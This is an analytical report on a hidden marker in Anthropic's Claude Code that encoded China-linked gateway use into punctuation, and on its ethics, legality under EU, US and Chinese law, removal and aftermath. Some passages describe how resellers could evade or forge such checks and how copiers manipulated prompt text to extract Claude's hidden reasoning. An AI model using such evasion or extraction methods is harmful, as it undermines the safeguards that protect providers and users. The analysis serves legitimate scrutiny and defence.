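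The marker was also inactive for most users, so they had good reason not to worry about what it sent, but that doesn't help justify hiding it from the others. A programmer behind a company gateway couldn't know whether it was active for her unless somebody read the code.

### Secret rules and secret checks

Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion still requires a further step from keeping the rules secret to keeping the existence of the check secret. Ordinary fraud detection shows why the rules can stay secret even when people know the check exists.

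A bank tells its customers that it monitors card payments, but it does not publish the amounts and patterns that make it block a card. A thief knows the bank is watching but not whether it will block a €300 purchase, so the monitoring works even though everyone knows about it. Anthropic later did something similar with its text watermark, which it announced while keeping the method secret.

Anthropic could likewise have disclosed some things about the marker and kept others back:

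| What Anthropic could disclose | Disclosed before 30 June 2026? | What a reseller could do with the knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| That it looks for resale and copying | Yes, in February | Very little |
| That Claude Code reports on the user's gateway and time zone | No | Start looking for the report |
| Where the report is in the request | No | Erase or forge it |
| Which addresses are on the lists | No | Move to another address |

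The bank comparison supports keeping the lists secret, and perhaps the punctuation, but not the fact that Claude Code reported on its users' settings. Anthropic had said in February that some of its new safeguards would be in its products, but nobody could have worked out from this that Claude Code would check the computer's time zone.

Defenders can reasonably reply that the marker could not have survived even a vague announcement, because revealing that this check existed would very nearly have revealed how it worked. The bank's rules run on the bank's computers, where a thief can only test them by trying to buy things, but the marker ran on the customer's computer. If Anthropic had announced in April that Claude Code reported on gateways, a reseller could have sent the same prompt through its usual address and a new one, then compared the requests byte by byte. Apart from identifiers that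 change anyway, the difference would have been one apostrophe.

But Anthropic could have chosen a different design, in which Claude Code sent the gateway's hostname in a named field and Anthropic's servers compared it with a list that never left the company. Users would have known about the check without resellers learning which addresses were on the list. The hidden marker was still better for users' privacy in one respect, because it sent only a category, while the named field would have given Anthropic the name of every company gateway whose operator let the field through.

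Anthropic also had methods that needed nothing new from the user's machine, such as looking for near-identical prompts across thousands of accounts. These are much closer to what a bank does, because they examine what customers have already sent. But they cannot show the address a user typed into the base URL setting, and that limitation is the best technical reason for putting any check in the client.

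### The case against secrecy

Thereallo's argument starts from the access coding agents have. Users can judge such a program only by what it does openly, and a hidden signal makes its maker's other assurances harder to believe.

One objection is that the marker used none of this special access. One developer added that careful people run coding agents under a separate user account that can't open their private files. That is good advice, but it would not have stopped the marker, because a program in a restricted account can still read the time and the address it sends requests to. The agent's access still matters because it determines how much a user stands to lose if the maker turns out to be untrustworthy.

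Some users can judge the program by its code as well as its open behaviour, as two developers did. But the marker had been in the public program for 89 days by then, and most users could not have done the same work. Anthropic gave them no help; *Du code secret et des marqueurs cachés* (2026), an article from the French technology site Clubic, reports that no release note mentioned the behaviour.

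Malwarebytes advises developers to record which versions of AI tools they run in sensitive environments, review updates at least briefly, and check requests captured in a test environment for unusual characters. Checking requests would not have revealed the marker on a machine where it was inactive. Several developers said they would rather use OpenAI's Codex, whose source code is public. Public code can also contain hidden behavior, but a function that swaps apostrophes according to the user's time zone would be much harder to explain there.

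Telemetry is the clearest example of how hiding the marker damaged other assurances. Anthropic offers a setting that turns telemetry off, but the marker most likely ignored it, so users who relied on that setting did not have an entirely accurate understanding of Claude Code.

It is harder to say how far the distrust should spread. Suppose, with invented figures, that a developer saw a 10 percent chance before the discovery that Claude Code contained some other undisclosed reporting. If she thinks a company that hides such reporting is five times as likely to ship the marker as one that doesn't, her odds rise from 1:9 to 5:9, or about 36 percent. If she thinks it is only twice as likely, her estimate rises to 18 percent. Nobody can measure the real ratio, but on any reasonable guess she should become more suspicious without becoming certain.

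Someone in the online discussion argued the other way, that a company secretly harvesting personal data would hardly need such a crude test. This has some merit, since the marker suggests that in spring 2026 Anthropic had no better way to learn which gateway a customer had entered. But it doesn't show whether Anthropic was collecting data that would be useless for finding resellers.

All of this supports Thereallo's own conclusion that "the correct reaction is scrutiny". It shows that Anthropic did something wrong only if a software maker owes its users notice when a program examines their settings and reports on them. Whether the law requires such notice is a separate question. Many critics took the duty to give notice for granted. One wrote that if disclosure would have made the check useless, that was Anthropic's problem and not his.

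The best reason for accepting a duty to tell users is that they could have acted on the information. A company might have had its gateway rewrite the date line, picked another tool, or decided it didn't care. By hiding the marker, Anthropic made that decision for them. The small size of the signal doesn't excuse this, because an honest user with little to lose from the check also had little reason to refuse it. On the public evidence, the wrong was modest and lay much more in the concealment than in the three-bit signal itself.

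### What a documented field would have cost

Thereallo proposed that Anthropic use an explicit, documented telemetry field, make the policy visible and mention the behaviour in the release notes. This would not have been unusual for the Claude Code team, which had publicly listed the session identifier it added for proxies in March.

One developer called the proposal naive, since a dishonest gateway can delete or rewrite any field it can find. Deleting the field would be risky, because a request from a recent version of Claude Code would stand out without it, but the gateway could easily replace the value with the one an ordinary direct customer sends. A digital signature would not prevent this, because the client would need the signing key and a reseller could extract it.

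Secrecy therefore let Anthropic identify traffic from resellers who would have forged an open field but had not found the hidden marker. Suppose there were 100 reseller gateways, of which 60 forwarded everything untouched and 40 had operators who read release notes and would forge an open field. An open field would identify 60 gateways. The hidden marker would identify all 100 if they were all on its lists, but once somebody published the method, it would do no better than the open field. Both would probably identify fewer gateways over time as careless operators copied careful ones.

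Whether that gain was worth having depends on what Anthropic wanted. If it wanted a single estimate of how much resale was going on, 100 gateways are much better than 60, and keeping the marker secret for a few weeks makes sense. Anthropic could then have removed it and told users about it. If it wanted lasting protection, the gain was small, because so many people inspect Claude Code that somebody was bound to find the marker. Belanger reports that Shihipar said the team had been meaning to remove the code for a while because it had stronger defences. By his account, the marker still exposed Anthropic to the risk of discovery after it had stopped being of much use.

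Nobody can quantify how much trust Anthropic would have gained by disclosing the field. An administrator at an insurance company could have found it in the manual, decided to leave it alone and forgotten about it. Some developers would have disliked a check aimed at China however openly Anthropic described it. But they could not have accused Anthropic of hiding it, and the marker became news because it was hidden.

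### The charge of hypocrisy

Belanger thought the marker "perhaps especially surprising" because Anthropic had angered the Trump administration by refusing to let the government use Claude "to surveil US users". eDiscovery Today's *Anthropic’s Anti-Surveillance Stance Rings Hollow with Secret Claude Tracker Discovery* made the criticism more directly, though it relied on her article for the facts. Belanger also reports that privacy advocates saw the code as evidence that Anthropic was willing to cross lines, but she doesn't name any of them.

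The dispute became public in September 2025, when *Anthropic irks White House with limits on models' use* (Albergotti, 2025) reported that the company had turned down contractors who worked with federal law enforcement. Two unnamed officials said the tasks it refused included surveillance of US citizens. Anthropic's policy restricted what the FBI, the Secret Service and the immigration agency ICE could do with Claude. It did not define "domestic surveillance", and the officials worried that Anthropic was applying the policy based on politics.

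In January 2026 the Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, began demanding contracts that allowed any lawful use of AI models. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) refused to drop two exceptions, for mass domestic surveillance and for fully autonomous weapons. He did not object to lawful foreign intelligence work. He worried that the government can buy records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant, and that AI could combine these scattered records into a full picture of anyone's life. Two civil liberties groups, ACLU and CDT (2026), supported Anthropic in court with a brief about how much data the department and other agencies collect.

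In Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*, Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said that the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans and that this was illegal anyway. The Pentagon still declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws. A judge in San Francisco struck down one designation in August, and an appeals court in Washington upheld the other in September by two votes to one, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which was still open in November.

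The marker was very different from the surveillance Amodei described. It applied to people who used Anthropic's product, and it reported at most three facts about their settings. The government programme he feared would cover people who had never dealt with the agency watching them, and would record where they went, what they read and whom they knew. A government can also imprison people, which is more serious than Anthropic closing their accounts. A shopkeeper can consistently oppose police phone taps and keep a camera over the till, but that camera is usually visible, whereas the marker was hidden.

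Anthropic had also never suggested that it would be lenient with Chinese companies. In the same statement, Amodei presents cutting off firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party as part of defending America's lead in AI. A check for Chinese gateways is consistent with that policy.

The charge of surveillance is still partly justified. Amodei argued that harmless details become revealing when somebody combines them, and the marker was most informative to Anthropic when combined with an account and an email address. But Anthropic was more inconsistent about openness, so the criticism on that point is stronger. It told the Pentagon in advance what it would not allow. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the dissenting judge, Karen Henderson, who thought the law was not meant for a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions".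 The marker also helped to enforce restrictions, and Anthropic was not upfront about it. Huxiu's summary of the article by 数字生命卡兹克 accuses Anthropic of breaking the principle of transparency that it promotes.

### What other developers made of it

Many developers were not bothered by the marker, and a few were impressed. One thought the punctuation was a fairly smart way to send a yes-or-no signal. Another recalled that groups of players in EVE Online, a space game, had years earlier swapped lookalike text characters in forum posts to find out who was leaking them. Others saw the marker as an obvious response to copying that Anthropic had complained about for months, and asked what harm it had done to ordinary customers. One compared it to a plastic owl in a garden, which scares off most birds and which nobody bothers to take down after buying something better.

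Some critics complained that Anthropic had implemented the marker badly. They said it could have moved more of the work to its servers or written the code to look like part of an ordinary feature. Disguising the code would have made the marker harder to find and the deception worse, so these critics wanted the opposite of what Thereallo wanted. These discussions don't show what most Claude Code users thought, since the people who join them are rarely typical.

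A more serious worry was that Anthropic might extend the practice. According to Huxiu's summary, developers around the world were asking whether it would aim similar hidden checks at other regions. Some expected it to target certain behaviour next, such as security research or attempts to get round Claude's safeguards.

Anthropic could easily have extended the marker to flag Russian users behind gateways by adding "Europe/Moscow" to a comparison that already contained two time zones. It had a motive, because its ban on foreign-controlled companies also covers Russia, Iran and North Korea. But the version Thereallo examined at the end of June still checked only for Chinese time zones, so there is no sign that the country check was being extended to other countries, at least in the client. Still, because the marker was hidden, Anthropic could have added Moscow in May without giving users any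 notice. If the marker had been a documented field, Anthropic would have had to either announce the change or leave the documentation false.

One critic predicted that if a Chinese program had secretly flagged American users, there would have been headlines about espionage. He is probably right. Anyone who defends the marker because it was coarse, mostly inactive and meant to enforce published terms would have to defend that program too, if its maker had published a ban on American customers.

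## What privacy law requires of such a check

As far as the public record shows, no court or regulator had ruled on the marker by early December 2026, and nobody had brought a lawsuit or formal complaint about it. *Anthropic's Claude Code Accused of Covertly Identifying China-Linked Users*, an entry in an incident database run by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, classes the marker as an "AI incident". But an AI system wrote the entry, and the reasoning given is about a boss whose use of AI made an office miserable, rather than the marker. The OECD warns that these entries don't represent its official views.

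Any legal analysis therefore has to rely on the published code and the general rules. European law is the strictest of the three most relevant systems, mainly because it protects the device as well as the data.

### Reading a device under European law

The closest rule is Article 5(3) of the ePrivacy Directive, a 2002 law best known for causing cookie banners. It allows a company to store information on a user's device, or access information already there, only with the user's informed consent. Consent is not required for access whose sole purpose is to transmit a communication, or for access that is strictly necessary to provide an online service the user has explicitly requested.

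The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national privacy regulators, has published guidelines on how far this rule reaches. The consultation draft is *Guidelines 2/2023 on Technical Scope of Art. 5(3) of ePrivacy Directive* (EDPB, 2023). The final version, whose Greek edition is *Κατευθυντήριες γραμμές 2/2023 σχετικά με το τεχνικό πεδίο εφαρμογής του άρθρου 5* (EDPB, 2024), sets out three tests.

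| Test | The EDPB's reading | The marker |
|---|---|---|
| Is it information? | Anything on the device counts, personal or not, whoever put it there | The base URL and the time zone are both settings on the computer |
| Is it on a user's equipment, connected to a public network? | Laptops and phones count, even if the user rents or borrows them | A programmer's laptop qualifies |
| Does somebody gain access to it? | Yes, if a company's software makes the device send the information out | Claude Code sent answers that it had worked out from the settings |

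Anthropic's best argument against the third test is that the date sentence contained only a category, so the settings themselves never left the computer. But under the EDPB's guidelines, a program may use information freely inside the device, and the rule applies once the information, or anything derived from it, leaves it. The draft said the rule "may apply" to derived information, and the final version says it does.

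Sending the request to somebody else's server, as often happened, also makes little legal difference. On the EDPB's reading, the company that instructs the device to send information can be different from the company that receives it, so a marked request to DeepSeek would still be covered even though Anthropic learned nothing from it. A request to a test proxy on the developer's own laptop would be different if the proxy forwarded nothing, because no information would have left the machine.

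These guidelines don't bind the courts, and a judge could find them too broad. Mondaq's legal commentary *EDPB reiterates its broad reading of the cookie rule* (2023) calls the interpretation very wide and warns of unintended consequences. Taken literally, the guidelines cover almost any program that reports the user's operating system to its maker. Still, regulators would probably start from this reading, under which the marker falls within Article 5(3).

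### Whether the check was strictly necessary

The EDPB says that whether an exception applies depends on the case and on national law, and stresses that a practice covered by the rule doesn't always need consent. Anthropic would have the most room to argue over whether an exception applies.

Claude Code has to read the base URL to know where to send a request, and it needs the time zone to give the model the right date. Those uses fit the exceptions easily. But the program also used these settings for a second purpose, the classification. In a 2012 opinion on cookies, the EDPB's predecessor advised that a cookie with several purposes is exempt from the consent rule only if every purpose qualifies. By the same reasoning, the classification needs its own exception.

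The marker seems very unlikely to qualify, because users of version 2.1.90, which didn't have it, got the same coding help as users of 2.1.91. Anthropic could reply that detecting resellers is part of providing the service, since a service overrun by them will not last long. The 2012 opinion accepts some security cookies, such as those that detect repeated failed logins. But those cookies protect the user's account, whereas the marker protected Anthropic's revenue and models.

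Britain kept its own version of the rule after leaving the EU, and its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 counts preventing or detecting fraud in connection with the requested service as strictly necessary. The EU directive has no such wording, so Anthropic would have a better chance of defending the check under British law than under EU law.

The directive's preamble also mentions spyware and hidden identifiers that enter a user's device unnoticed, and allows them only for legitimate purposes and with the user's knowledge. Stopping resale may be a legitimate purpose, but users didn't know about the check. A preamble only guides interpretation, but this one supports the same conclusion as the article. The marker therefore most likely needed consent in the EU, which Anthropic never asked for.

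### The complaint about Claude Desktop

Alexander Hanff, a privacy specialist who writes the blog That Privacy Guy, had already accused Anthropic of breaking this article with a different product. In April 2026 he found that the Claude Desktop app had put browser connection files on his computer. These files specify which program on the computer a browser extension may communicate with. Hanff had not installed the Claude extension that the files were for.

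He sent Anthropic a cease-and-desist letter, giving it 72 hours to release an update that removed the files. Otherwise, he said, he would file civil complaints, as well as criminal complaints under a Maltese law against installing data or software without authorisation. By then, his first post had been read more than 150,000 times, but Anthropic had not replied to him or commented publicly. He published the letter before the deadline, so it doesn't show whether he carried out the threat.

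Hanff says Article 5(3) requires the user to be fully informed and give "explicit consent", unless the storage or access is strictly necessary for the service the user requested. His reading is slightly too strict, because the article requires only consent, and European law generally reserves "explicit" consent for riskier cases such as health data. He also leaves out the exception for transmitting a communication, though it would hardly cover Anthropic's files for an extension he didn't have.

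Hanff's case is legally simpler than one about the marker would be. Claude Desktop stored files on his computer, and the article explicitly covers storage, so nobody has to argue about derived information. The marker involved reading settings and sending out a result, which makes the legal argument longer. But the marker was arguably more intrusive, because Hanff doesn't allege in his letter that the connection files sent anything to Anthropic, and a user could find those files by looking in the right folder.

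### When three bits become personal data

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies only to personal data, meaning information about an identified or identifiable person. A curly apostrophe with slashes is not by itself about anyone in particular, but it becomes personal data once Anthropic receives it with a subscriber's login or email address, because Anthropic can then tell that this customer uses a listed gateway and has a computer set to Chinese time.

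The EU's highest court went further in 2016, in a case brought by the German politician Patrick Breyer. It ruled that a changing internet address can be personal data for a website operator that can legally get the internet provider's help to identify the visitor. Anthropic often wouldn't have needed such help, because the same request included the identifying details.

If fifty engineers share one company key and the gateway removes the other identifiers, the marker describes only the company, and the GDPR probably doesn't apply. Article 5(3) of the ePrivacy Directive would still apply, because the EDPB reads it as protecting equipment that belongs to companies as well as individuals.

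Under the GDPR, a company can process personal data without consent if the processing is necessary for a legitimate interest and the person's own interests don't outweigh it. The regulation's preamble gives fraud prevention as an example, which fits resellers with stolen credit cards quite well. It fits less well for a programmer who uses her Chinese employer's relay, since she may be breaking Anthropic's terms without defrauding anybody, though enforcing a contract can also be a legitimate interest.

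Anthropic would still have to show that it needed the check and that the balance was fair. It could argue that the marker sent very little and that traffic patterns on its own servers could not reveal a user's base URL. But under the preamble, what people reasonably expect also matters, and few would expect a coding tool to send information about them through punctuation. The EDPB has also warned that legitimate interest is not a last resort for companies without another legal basis, heise online's *EU data protection experts* reports. Still, Anthropic has a respectable case, particularly if a person reviewed the evidence before the company closed any account.

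A legitimate interest under the GDPR would not make the check lawful under Article 5(3) of the ePrivacy Directive, which has no exception for legitimate interests. A company needs to satisfy both laws, and the ePrivacy rule applies first because it governs the software's reading of the device.

### The separate duty to inform

The GDPR requires a company to tell people what it is doing with their data, even if it has a valid legal basis. When the company collects data directly from a person, Article 13 requires it to explain its purposes, its legal basis, who receives the data and how long it keeps them.

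The main argument for hiding the marker was that disclosure would have made it useless. Article 14 of the GDPR lets a company not inform people if doing so would seriously impair its purpose in using the data, but that article covers data obtained from a source other than the person concerned. Article 13, which covers data collected from the person, has no such exception, and the marker's data came from the user's own computer. National laws can add exceptions, so the answer might differ in some EU countries.

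Article 13 doesn't oblige a company to publish its detection rules. Anthropic could probably have complied with one sentence saying that Claude Code reports the time zone and the type of gateway so that the company can detect unauthorised resale.

### What Anthropic's documents said

The privacy policy in force while the marker was in public releases took effect on 12 January 2026. Anthropic published a new policy on 8 June, but it took effect on 8 July, after the marker was removed. A comparison of the two by ConductAtlas, a site that tracks changes in companies' terms, shows that the January policy already disclosed that users' devices automatically send information about how they install and use Anthropic's services. It also allowed Anthropic to use personal data to investigate fraud, abuse and violations of its usage policy, and to enforce its terms.

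An older, undated version of Anthropic's *Privacy Policy* is more specific, listing "time zone setting" and a location derived from the IP address as device information. The January policy introduced its device information with the same sentence, so it very probably kept the time zone in the list. In September 2025, Anthropic had also added device location to the policy's section on legal grounds for using data.

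A subscriber who read all this carefully could have known that Anthropic might collect a time zone and use personal data to combat abuse. This gives Anthropic a better defence than most coverage of the marker suggested. But the older list doesn't mention the address in the base URL setting or the type of server behind it. Anthropic could argue that the phrase "connection information" covers both, though the phrase is hard to rely on because it is vague enough to cover almost anything.

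Programmers at companies were worse off, although they were among the honest users most likely to have a gateway. The January policy did not apply where Anthropic processed data on behalf of commercial customers, so an employee had to look at the employer's policy instead. The employer could not have explained the check there, because it did not know about it. This exclusion wouldn't necessarily protect Anthropic. Under the GDPR, a supplier that uses a customer's data for its own purposes becomes responsible for that use, and Anthropic was using the data to catch resellers, which was not the employer's purpose.

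Claude Code also has its own data-usage page, which, according to Penligent, describes performance measurements and error reports sent through a service called Sentry. Neither description covers the marker, and opting out of telemetry most likely did not turn it off.

Anthropic also said in the January policy that it made no decisions with legal or similarly significant effects on people by automated means alone. That might have been untrue if its servers had automatically closed accounts because of an apostrophe, but nobody has shown that they did.

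### Whether European law changed in 2026

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amending these rules in a package called the Digital Omnibus. The EU debated the changes through 2026 but had not adopted them by December. According to Kennedys' *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package*, two new GDPR articles would govern reading data from a device when it involved an individual's personal data, and Article 5(3) would continue to cover other cases.

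The member states agreed on their position on 21 October 2026, as the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced. White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that the states want to keep the current definition of personal data and drop the consent requirement in some cases, such as providing a service, measuring an audience and keeping the user's device secure. The European Parliament had not yet settled its position, so the final negotiations could not begin. In mid-November, the German site Netzpolitik's topic page, *Digitaler Omnibus*, still described the GDPR changes as planned.

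The new exceptions would not obviously have covered the marker anyway. Resale doesn't threaten the security of the user's device. If Anthropic only wanted to count how many people used each type of gateway, it could try calling that audience measurement, but this would be hard to reconcile with Shihipar's explanation that the marker was there to prevent abuse.

### Deception under American law

The United States has no general federal rule requiring consent before a program reads a setting. The main federal law here is Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which prohibits unfair or deceptive business practices. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices.

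The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) does not treat every omission as deception. In a 1984 case about International Harvester tractors that could spray hot fuel, it distinguished half-truths from pure omissions. A half-truth can be deceptive because the missing fact makes what the company did say misleading. If the company has said nothing on the subject, the FTC asks whether its silence was unfair.

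The case against Anthropic would therefore depend on what it had told users, and the telemetry setting is the most promising basis for one. In 2016 the FTC accused InMobi, an advertising company, of working out people's locations from nearby Wi-Fi networks even when they had refused location access. A developer who turned telemetry off could make a similar complaint. Anthropic would answer that it had promised only that the setting would stop measurements of performance and use, and that the marker was a fraud check. The result would depend on the exact wording and how an ordinary programmer understood it.

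The privacy policy would help Anthropic, but general terms don't always protect a company. In 2009 the FTC acted against the retailer Sears, which had paid customers $10 to install software that it said would track their "online browsing". The software also recorded details of online bank statements and prescriptions, and Sears disclosed this only deep in a licence agreement. The marker collected far less, so leaving it out of the documents would be easier to excuse.

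Unfairness would be harder to prove. The FTC must show a substantial injury that consumers could not reasonably avoid and that the benefits don't outweigh. Users couldn't avoid a check they didn't know about, but collecting three bits of information about their settings is unlikely to count as a substantial injury. The case would be stronger if someone had wrongly lost an account because of the marker.

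### China's consent rule and its reach abroad

China's Personal Information Protection Law, in force since November 2021, makes consent the main ground for handling personal information. It allows other grounds, such as a contract with the person concerned or a legal duty, but has no general equivalent of the GDPR's legitimate interest. Consent must be informed and voluntary, and the company has to explain its purpose and what kinds of information it handles. If the law applied to the marker, Anthropic would struggle to find a ground for it. It might rely on its contract with a subscriber, but would have to show that the check was necessary to perform that contract.

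The law can apply to a foreign company that handles the information of people inside China, whatever their nationality, in order to offer them goods or services. Anthropic would say that it was trying not to serve these people. But the law also applies to companies that analyse or assess the behaviour of people in China. Choosing a reseller's gateway is arguably behaviour, though a time zone hardly is. It would be odd if banning the people it was checking exempted Anthropic from this rule.

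The law covers only identifiable people, so it would be easier to apply to someone who sent requests from a personal account through an employer's relay than to a reseller's customer whose gateway removed the email address and other identifiers. That customer might have no claim. The law would not cover a Chinese student in California but could cover a German engineer visiting Shanghai.

Fines under this law can reach 50 million yuan or 5 percent of a company's turnover in the previous year, but China would struggle to collect them from an American company that doesn't do business there. The authorities can also forbid others to supply personal information to a foreign company that has violated people's rights, which would give Chinese employers another reason to keep their staff off Claude Code. China responded publicly to the marker with a security warning, not a ruling under this law.

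## The removal, and the reaction in China

Thariq Shihipar posted Anthropic's explanation on X on 30 June, the day the two developers published their findings. The Decoder quotes almost all of it. He made five claims, and outsiders can check some of them much better than others.

| Shihipar's claim | What outsiders can check |
|---|---|
| Anthropic launched the experiment in March | The code was in public releases from 2 April, and any earlier trial was internal |
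| Its purpose was to stop distillation and abuse by resellers | The lists fit, because they contain resellers and Chinese AI companies |
| The team has "landed stronger mitigations since then" | Anthropic described several measures in September but did not connect them with the marker |
| The team had been meaning to remove it "for a while" | Nothing |
| The removal would be complete in "tomorrow's release" | Two releases came out around that time, and Anthropic mentioned the removal in the notes for neither |

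The claim that the team already wanted to remove the marker is convenient but believable, since software teams often leave old experiments in place for months because nobody gets round to removing them. Version 2.1.196, built the day before the discovery, still contained the marker. Once the marker was public, the team made the change to remove it within about a day, so there was no great technical obstacle. If the team did already want to remove it, doing so can't have been a high priority.

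Anthropic said little more in the following days. It had not replied to Belanger when her article appeared on 6 July. It also declined to confirm whether its terms or privacy policy had ever disclosed the feature, according to Noqta's *Anthropic's Claude Code Had a Hidden Mechanism Fingerprinting China-Linked Proxy Users* (2026), which summarises a report in The Register. This refusal is a little surprising, since the privacy policy gave the company at least a partial defence.

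Penligent says a proper technical account would have to cover the affected versions, what the servers did with the marker, how long Anthropic kept the results, and which release removed every part of the code. As far as the public record shows, Anthropic had not published one by early December.

### Version 2.1.197 or 2.1.198

Most accounts say that version 2.1.197 removed the marker, but they disagree about when it was released. Agentpedia says the early hours of 1 July, and Noqta, whose article is credited to "AI Bot", says 2 July. Anthropic's *v2.1.197* page on GitHub is timestamped 17:56 on 30 June. If that is UTC, it was 01:56 on 1 July in Beijing, which would explain Agentpedia's date.

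The GitHub date doesn't fit Shihipar's promise very well. *Claude Code Exposed for Built-in Hidden Code That Sneakily Tags Chinese Users* (Rocky, 2026) reproduces Shihipar's post with the date 30 June, so "tomorrow's release" should have come out on 1 July. Anthropic's *v2.1.198* came out that day at 20:45, when it was already 2 July in Beijing, the date on which IT之家 expected the corrected version.

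Apart from the press reports, the main evidence that version 2.1.197 removed the marker is a later Chinese government warning that listed only versions up to 2.1.196 as affected. But none of the coverage of that warning describes a test of 2.1.197. Shihipar wrote that the marker would be "fully" rolled back, so the team may have removed it in two steps.

The release notes don't show which version removed the marker, because they don't mention the removal. The notes for 2.1.197 have a single entry, which introduces the model Claude Sonnet 5. The notes for 2.1.198 have more than 30 entries, including a change to how gateways choose between providers, a fix to table borders and the removal of a setup wizard, so Anthropic evidently did list other removals.

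Adnane Khan's report confirmed that the marker was present in three versions up to 2.1.196, but no named researcher seems to have published a similar check of later versions. Still, the removal very probably happened. By July a great many people knew exactly which sentence to look at, and some of them would have been eager to expose Anthropic if the marker were still there. Version 2.1.198 is the first likely to be free of it.

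The removal affected only updated copies of Claude Code. If a company had kept its staff on a version from May, their computers would have continued to produce the marker whenever they used a custom base URL. Nobody outside Anthropic knows whether its servers still read the marker.

### How to check a client

Malwarebytes recommends recording the version and hash of each AI client. The command "claude --version" shows Claude Code's version. A hash is a value computed from the whole program file, and changing even one byte produces a different value. Thereallo published the hash of a copy of version 2.1.196, which begins with 6fc6e61a. An administrator who gets the same full value has the identical file, which contains the marker. Builds for other operating systems have different hashes.

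A hash identifies a file but says nothing about whether the file behaves well. A valid signature doesn't either, since Anthropic had properly signed the copy that Thereallo took apart. To learn what the program sends, somebody has to record its requests, under conditions that would have triggered the marker:

1. Set up a recording proxy on a test network, under a hostname that contains one of the keywords, such as deepseek-test.example.com.
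2. Set the test computer's time zone to Asia/Shanghai and point the custom base URL at the proxy.
3. Send one prompt from version 2.1.196 and save the request that contains the date.
4. Repeat this with the newer version and compare the bytes of the two date sentences.

Version 2.1.196 should produce the modifier letter apostrophe (bytes ca bc) and a date with slashes. If the newer version produces a plain apostrophe and hyphens, the marker is gone from that sentence. The old version is a control, because without it an ordinary date could mean that the tester had mistyped the hostname.

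This test finds only the known marker. To look for others, a tester can send the same prompt twice with one setting changed and examine every difference between the requests. Identifiers will differ anyway, and only the first request from each run is comparable, because later requests include the model's earlier answers, which vary.

Even changing one setting at a time can miss a signal that depends on two settings at once, as the marker's time-zone flag depended on a custom base URL. With ten yes-or-no settings, changing one at a time takes 11 runs, including the one with nothing changed, while trying every combination takes 2¹⁰ = 1,024. A large company could automate that many runs, but a freelancer will reasonably not bother.

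### The stronger measures

Shihipar didn't say what had replaced the marker. One possibility is identity checks, which Anthropic began requiring from some users in April, after the experiment started. A spokesman, Michael Aciman, had also told WIRED that the company uses identity verification to help enforce its rules.

The fullest description came in September, in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026). The company looks for metadata and irregular activity that suggest a reseller's network, then tries to identify the organisation behind it. Closing individual accounts is not always enough. When Anthropic banned one pool of nearly 5,000 accounts that it attributed to Alibaba, the traffic quickly moved to a second pool.

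Anthropic also runs classifiers, programs that sort requests automatically, to recognise attempts to extract Claude's abilities. If it is confident that requests belong to an extraction campaign, it blocks them and bans the accounts. It strengthened these classifiers when it launched its Fable 5 model, which was out by the end of June, so they may well be part of what Shihipar meant.

Two further measures make Claude's output less useful to a copier. Claude now summarises its internal reasoning, so a student model learns less from a stolen transcript. From Fable 5.1 onwards, new API accounts also can't alter the part of a conversation that comes before Claude's reasoning. The reasoning is encrypted, but copiers had been editing the text before it to trick Claude into writing it out. Unlike the marker, these measures can work even if Anthropic doesn't know who the copier is.

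These measures are probably stronger than a marker of three bits based on settings that anyone can change, but they didn't stop the copying. Anthropic says it observed over 12.1 million exchanges attributable to DeepSeek in 14 days of July, or about 860,000 a day.

For honest users, the identity checks have one clear advantage over the marker. If Anthropic wrongly suspects them of resale, they find out and can respond by showing a document, but they have to hand over far more personal information than the marker sent.

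### Alibaba's ban

Alibaba was the first large company to act. On 3 July an insider confirmed to the Chinese business magazine Caixin that it had decided to ban Anthropic's tools. According to Caixin's *Alibaba Bans Staff From Using Anthropic AI Tools Over Security Concerns* (2026), the ban started on 10 July and required staff to uninstall Anthropic's models and agent products and switch to Qoder, Alibaba's own coding assistant. Alibaba also put Claude Code on its list of high-risk software. In a memo that Belanger quotes from the South China Morning Post, it gave "back-door risks" as the reason and said it had carried out a "comprehensive evaluation".

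The memo gives no technical findings. If Alibaba's engineers had found a way for outsiders to get into staff computers, waiting a week to remove the program would have been reckless. The week was more likely meant to give programmers time to move their work to another tool. Staff could also have installed a newer version by 3 July, so the marker alone didn't require a permanent ban.

Alibaba had other reasons to worry. On 10 June, a little over three weeks before the ban, Anthropic had accused operators linked to the company of distilling Claude on a huge scale. The marker's domain list also included what looks like one of Alibaba's internal addresses. Belanger reports that a source told Reuters the company could face legal and compliance risks if Anthropic caught it breaking the terms of use.

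Anthropic's ownership rule had barred Alibaba's staff from using Claude Code since September 2025, so Alibaba's ban in July covered a product its employees were already not allowed to use. The ban also gave Qoder a large group of users who could no longer choose its competitor. The security concern could still be sincere, since a company has sensible grounds for keeping its code away from a rival's agent, but those grounds would have applied equally in March.

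### The warning of 8 July

The Chinese government responded on Wednesday 8 July through a cybersecurity platform of its industry ministry. English-language reports call the platform the National Vulnerability Database (NVDB), while a Taiwanese report from TechNews, *稱 Claude Code 藏後門，工信部公告建議中國使用者解除安裝* (2026), calls it the ministry's Common Network-product Vulnerability Database.

The platform warned of a "backdoor" in versions 2.1.91 to 2.1.196. According to Reuters' summary, a built-in monitoring mechanism could send sensitive information, including users' location and "identity-related identifiers", to remote servers without their consent. The platform called this a severe threat. It told organisations to check their systems immediately and uninstall or upgrade the affected versions, according to CBS News' *China warns of "security backdoor" in Anthropic AI coding tool*.

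Most of these statements have some basis in the code, but several are exaggerated. The version range is right or nearly right. It starts with the release in which Schmalbach and LegitMichel777 first found the marker and ends with the one Thereallo examined. The platform could have copied both version numbers from the news.

The time-zone flag indicated location only roughly. Its two time zones together cover a country of 1.4 billion people, so the marker could not distinguish a user in Beijing from one in Guangzhou. But it could distinguish a probable user in China from one in Germany, which was the one detail that mattered to somebody hiding from Anthropic that they were in China.

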